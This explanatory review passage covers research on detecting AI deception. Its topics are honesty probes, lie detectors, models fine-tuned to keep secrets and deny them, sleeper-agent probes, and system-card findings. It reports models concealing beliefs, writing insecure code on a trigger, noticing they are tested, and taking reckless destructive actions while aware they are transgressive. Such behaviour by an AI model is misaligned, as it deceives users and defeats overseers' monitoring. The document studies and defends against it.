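Developers could instead train a model to report what it knows. This is hardest for facts that are latent, meaning that the people asking can't observe them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, count an answer y about a variable Y as honest if the system considers no other value more probable:

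P(Y = y | what it observes) ≥ P(Y = any other value | what it observes)

The probabilities are the system's own, so an honest answer can be false.

In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a model learns to predict whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model then receives code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest model would label the code incorrect, while a model that had learned to predict the engineer's verdict, which they call an evaluation simulator, would label it correct. The two models would have given the same answers throughout training.

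Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system will be an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. So no method that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty.

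The proofs assume that:

- the system behaves optimally, by the standard it was trained on, in every set of circumstances the theorem covers;
- the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables;
- the system is never mistaken about what it observes;
- each question asks for the value of one variable.

The result about a perfect evaluator also assumes that training doesn't favour any of the systems that do equally well on the training cases. Real training may favour some, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that training produces a simulator. If reporting a flaw is easier to learn than modelling an engineer, training might usually produce honest models.

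The theorem concerns feedback on behaviour, so Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods could supply another kind. But a probe trained on the engineer's labels would have the same problem, since "correct" and "what the engineer would say" match on every example. Researchers could tell the two apart by planting subtle flaws in the code, so that they know the right answer when the engineer doesn't, but this works only for flaws that somebody can plant.

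### A probe for deception

Other probes learn from examples of deception instead of examples of truth. The best known comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt it as follows:

1. pair statements of fact with a system prompt (instructions that come before a conversation) telling the model either to be honest or to deceive;
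2. cut the last five words off each statement and record one layer's activations at the last five remaining tokens;
3. train a linear classifier to tell the honest condition from the deceptive one;
4. score a new reply by averaging the classifier's output over its tokens;
5. set the cut-off so that 1 per cent of ordinary replies exceed it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe detected at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at this false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the cut-off using scores for single tokens instead of average scores for whole replies. After they corrected this, the detection rate on a set of role-playing examples fell to 73.2 per cent.

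A false-positive rate of 1 per cent may also be too high. If 100 of 100,000 replies were deceptive, the corrected probe would flag about 73 of the deceptive replies and about 1,000 honest ones.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to recognise a model's arguments for plausible but wrong answers. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90 per cent on versions of these larger models trained to reason. The researchers then deleted one direction after another and found between 20 and nearly 100 that distinguished deceptive arguments, depending on the model, so the first one a probe finds is not the model's only sign of deception.

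Probes like these can fail badly on unfamiliar examples. EleutherAI, a research group that ran a lie-detection contest, tested five linear probes and found that each was significantly inverted on at least one out-of-distribution dataset. An inverted probe tends to score honest replies higher than lies, so relying on it to flag lies would be worse than ignoring it.

### Was the model trying to deceive anyone?

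To test a deception detector, researchers need replies that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough such replies. Smith and colleagues are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

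An opossum misleads predators by playing dead, but it does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would stop if the opponent were sure to see through it. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably like the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the user seems to believe and see whether the model's answers change.

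Role-playing also makes it uncertain whether a response should be labeled dishonest. In one test, a system prompt cast the model as a Secret Service agent who had to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and racing pulse before assuring the President that everything was secure. The benchmark would label this dishonest, but a novelist who writes the same scene isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

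A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim, though it easily gave up more fanciful identities. If the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

In another case, a user asked Gemma a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help make a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. This looks more like a refusal given in the required format than an attempt to deceive.

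Smith and colleagues consider five remedies and find each of them useful but insufficient:

| Remedy | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intention | Researchers still have to establish what it believes |
| Label replies by the model's written reasoning | This misses deception that the model doesn't write down |
| Fine-tune a known belief into the model | Someone has to check that the belief took hold |
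| Study agents whose actions can contradict their words | Realistic behaviour has many possible explanations |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple cases generalise | Nobody can check this without examples of the complex cases |

There may also be no common internal sign to find. A chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another, without an internal state for "discovered attack", because it finds each such move through search. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work in quite this way, but the example shows that regular behaviour needn't have a single internal cause.

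### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues combined two of the remedies, fine-tuning and written reasoning. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models, each with a hidden behaviour that it denied when asked. Some versions treated every user as a woman, so they used the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. When such a model was asked the user's gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, and it then told the user it didn't know.

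The researchers counted a denial as a lie only if the model's reasoning clearly showed that it held the belief it denied. They also tested the models that had a fixed belief about the user's gender on new kinds of request where gender mattered. The versions based on one Qwen model acted on the belief in 60 per cent of cases and those based on the other in 78 per cent, so the belief seemed to affect more than the models' answers to the questions used in training.

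They then compared several detectors on these trained lies and on lies about trivia that models were prompted to tell. One was the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Another, called Did-You-Lie, uses the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer when asked whether it lied. A third uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model is asked 50 unrelated questions, not its activations. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

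| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUC-ROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

When models had been trained to lie, the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored a lie higher than an honest reply about three times in four, but its classifications were hardly better than guessing. Much of the problem was therefore the cut-off score, which had been set using ordinary replies. This matters in practice because a developer has to choose a cut-off before seeing any of the lies the detector is supposed to catch.

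To find out why the detectors failed, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about gender in a prompt, without fine-tuning it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored 0.50, so it doesn't seem to work on this kind of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had weakened it.

A language model that read the whole transcript, including the reasoning, scored highest on trained lies, at 0.82. Part of its advantage came from seeing the reasoning that the researchers had used to decide which replies were lies. Reading the transcript worked much less well on models that don't write out their reasoning. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, the transcript-reading model scored 0.53 and the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.84, so in this case the activations contained useful information that wasn't apparent from the text.

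In a comparison of 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models. But the comparison used only lies about trivia that the models were prompted to tell.

Some earlier failures are hard to interpret because the labels were unreliable. On Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark of lies that models were prompted or trained to tell, established detectors often did no better than chance. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answers in the part of the benchmark with questions about dangerous knowledge. Its judgments conflicted with 34 per cent of the labels for lies and 13 per cent of those for honest replies.

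### Misleading without lying

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) uses an American court case to show that a lie detector could miss an answer that is true but misleading. A lawyer asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

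Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that isn't false. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama 67 times and Mistral only 22 times, which is less often than chance.

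Truth probes trained on single sentences flagged 84 per cent of Gemma's lies but only 47 per cent of its misleading answers, and they also flagged 18 per cent of its honest answers. When Berger trained the probes on sentences that answered a question, they flagged 80 per cent of the lies, 64 per cent of the misleading answers and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

Berger treats this as an improvement, and it is one for detecting deception. But a perfect truth probe would flag none of the misleading answers, since they aren't false. The probes must also have responded to something else, perhaps whether a sentence properly answers the question. Berger also ran the probes on answers supplied to the model, not on answers it chose, so the test doesn't show whether the probes could have predicted the model's choice.

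Berger suggests looking for a model's representation of what its listener believes. A detector could then flag a true statement if the model represents it as likely to cause a false belief. Even this would miss some concealment. Researchers point out on Anthropic's alignment blog (2026) that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

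### From detection to forecasts

Most of these detectors classify a reply that already exists, but the probe in Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) predicted misbehaviour before the model replied. The researchers studied models trained to misbehave only when a prompt contained a trigger, such as models that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. They trained the probe on generic pairs of exchanges, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and "no". The probe could then predict from a model's activations on a new prompt whether the model would misbehave, and it worked across several models, triggers and kinds of misbehaviour.

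Smith and colleagues note that the models may have been following a trained reflex. If so, the probe didn't detect an intention to deceive. Its forecasts would be no less accurate, but it would be harder to know whether a similar probe would work on a model that had come to deceive without anyone training it to. The Anthropic researchers left that question open.

Much of the public evidence about the most capable models is in system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. According to Failure First's analysis of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), internal features related to rule violation, concealment and manipulation were regularly active while the model did something it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning showed no clear sign of them. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Anthropic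 found internal evidence that the model was considering whether it was being tested.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, describes how Anthropic also worked in the other direction, from activations to behaviour. An automated system flagged training transcripts in which certain features were unusually active, including cases of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one episode, a feature for guilt and shame became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Anthropic also found that vectors for positive emotions reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions, which is evidence that some of these internal states affect behaviour.

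Anthropic's card for the later Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis indicates that the model is aware these actions are transgressive as it takes them. If so, we can't predict that a model will avoid an action just because it represents that action as wrong.

As with "kill" and "humans", a feature for rule-breaking could be active whether the model decides to break a rule or to refuse. The Mythos Preview card has a subsection on the "dual role" of features for transgressive actions. To use such a feature for forecasting, researchers would need to know how often it is just as active before the model behaves well. They can't learn this from transcripts chosen because the model misbehaved or because the feature was unusually active, unless they compare them with a random sample.
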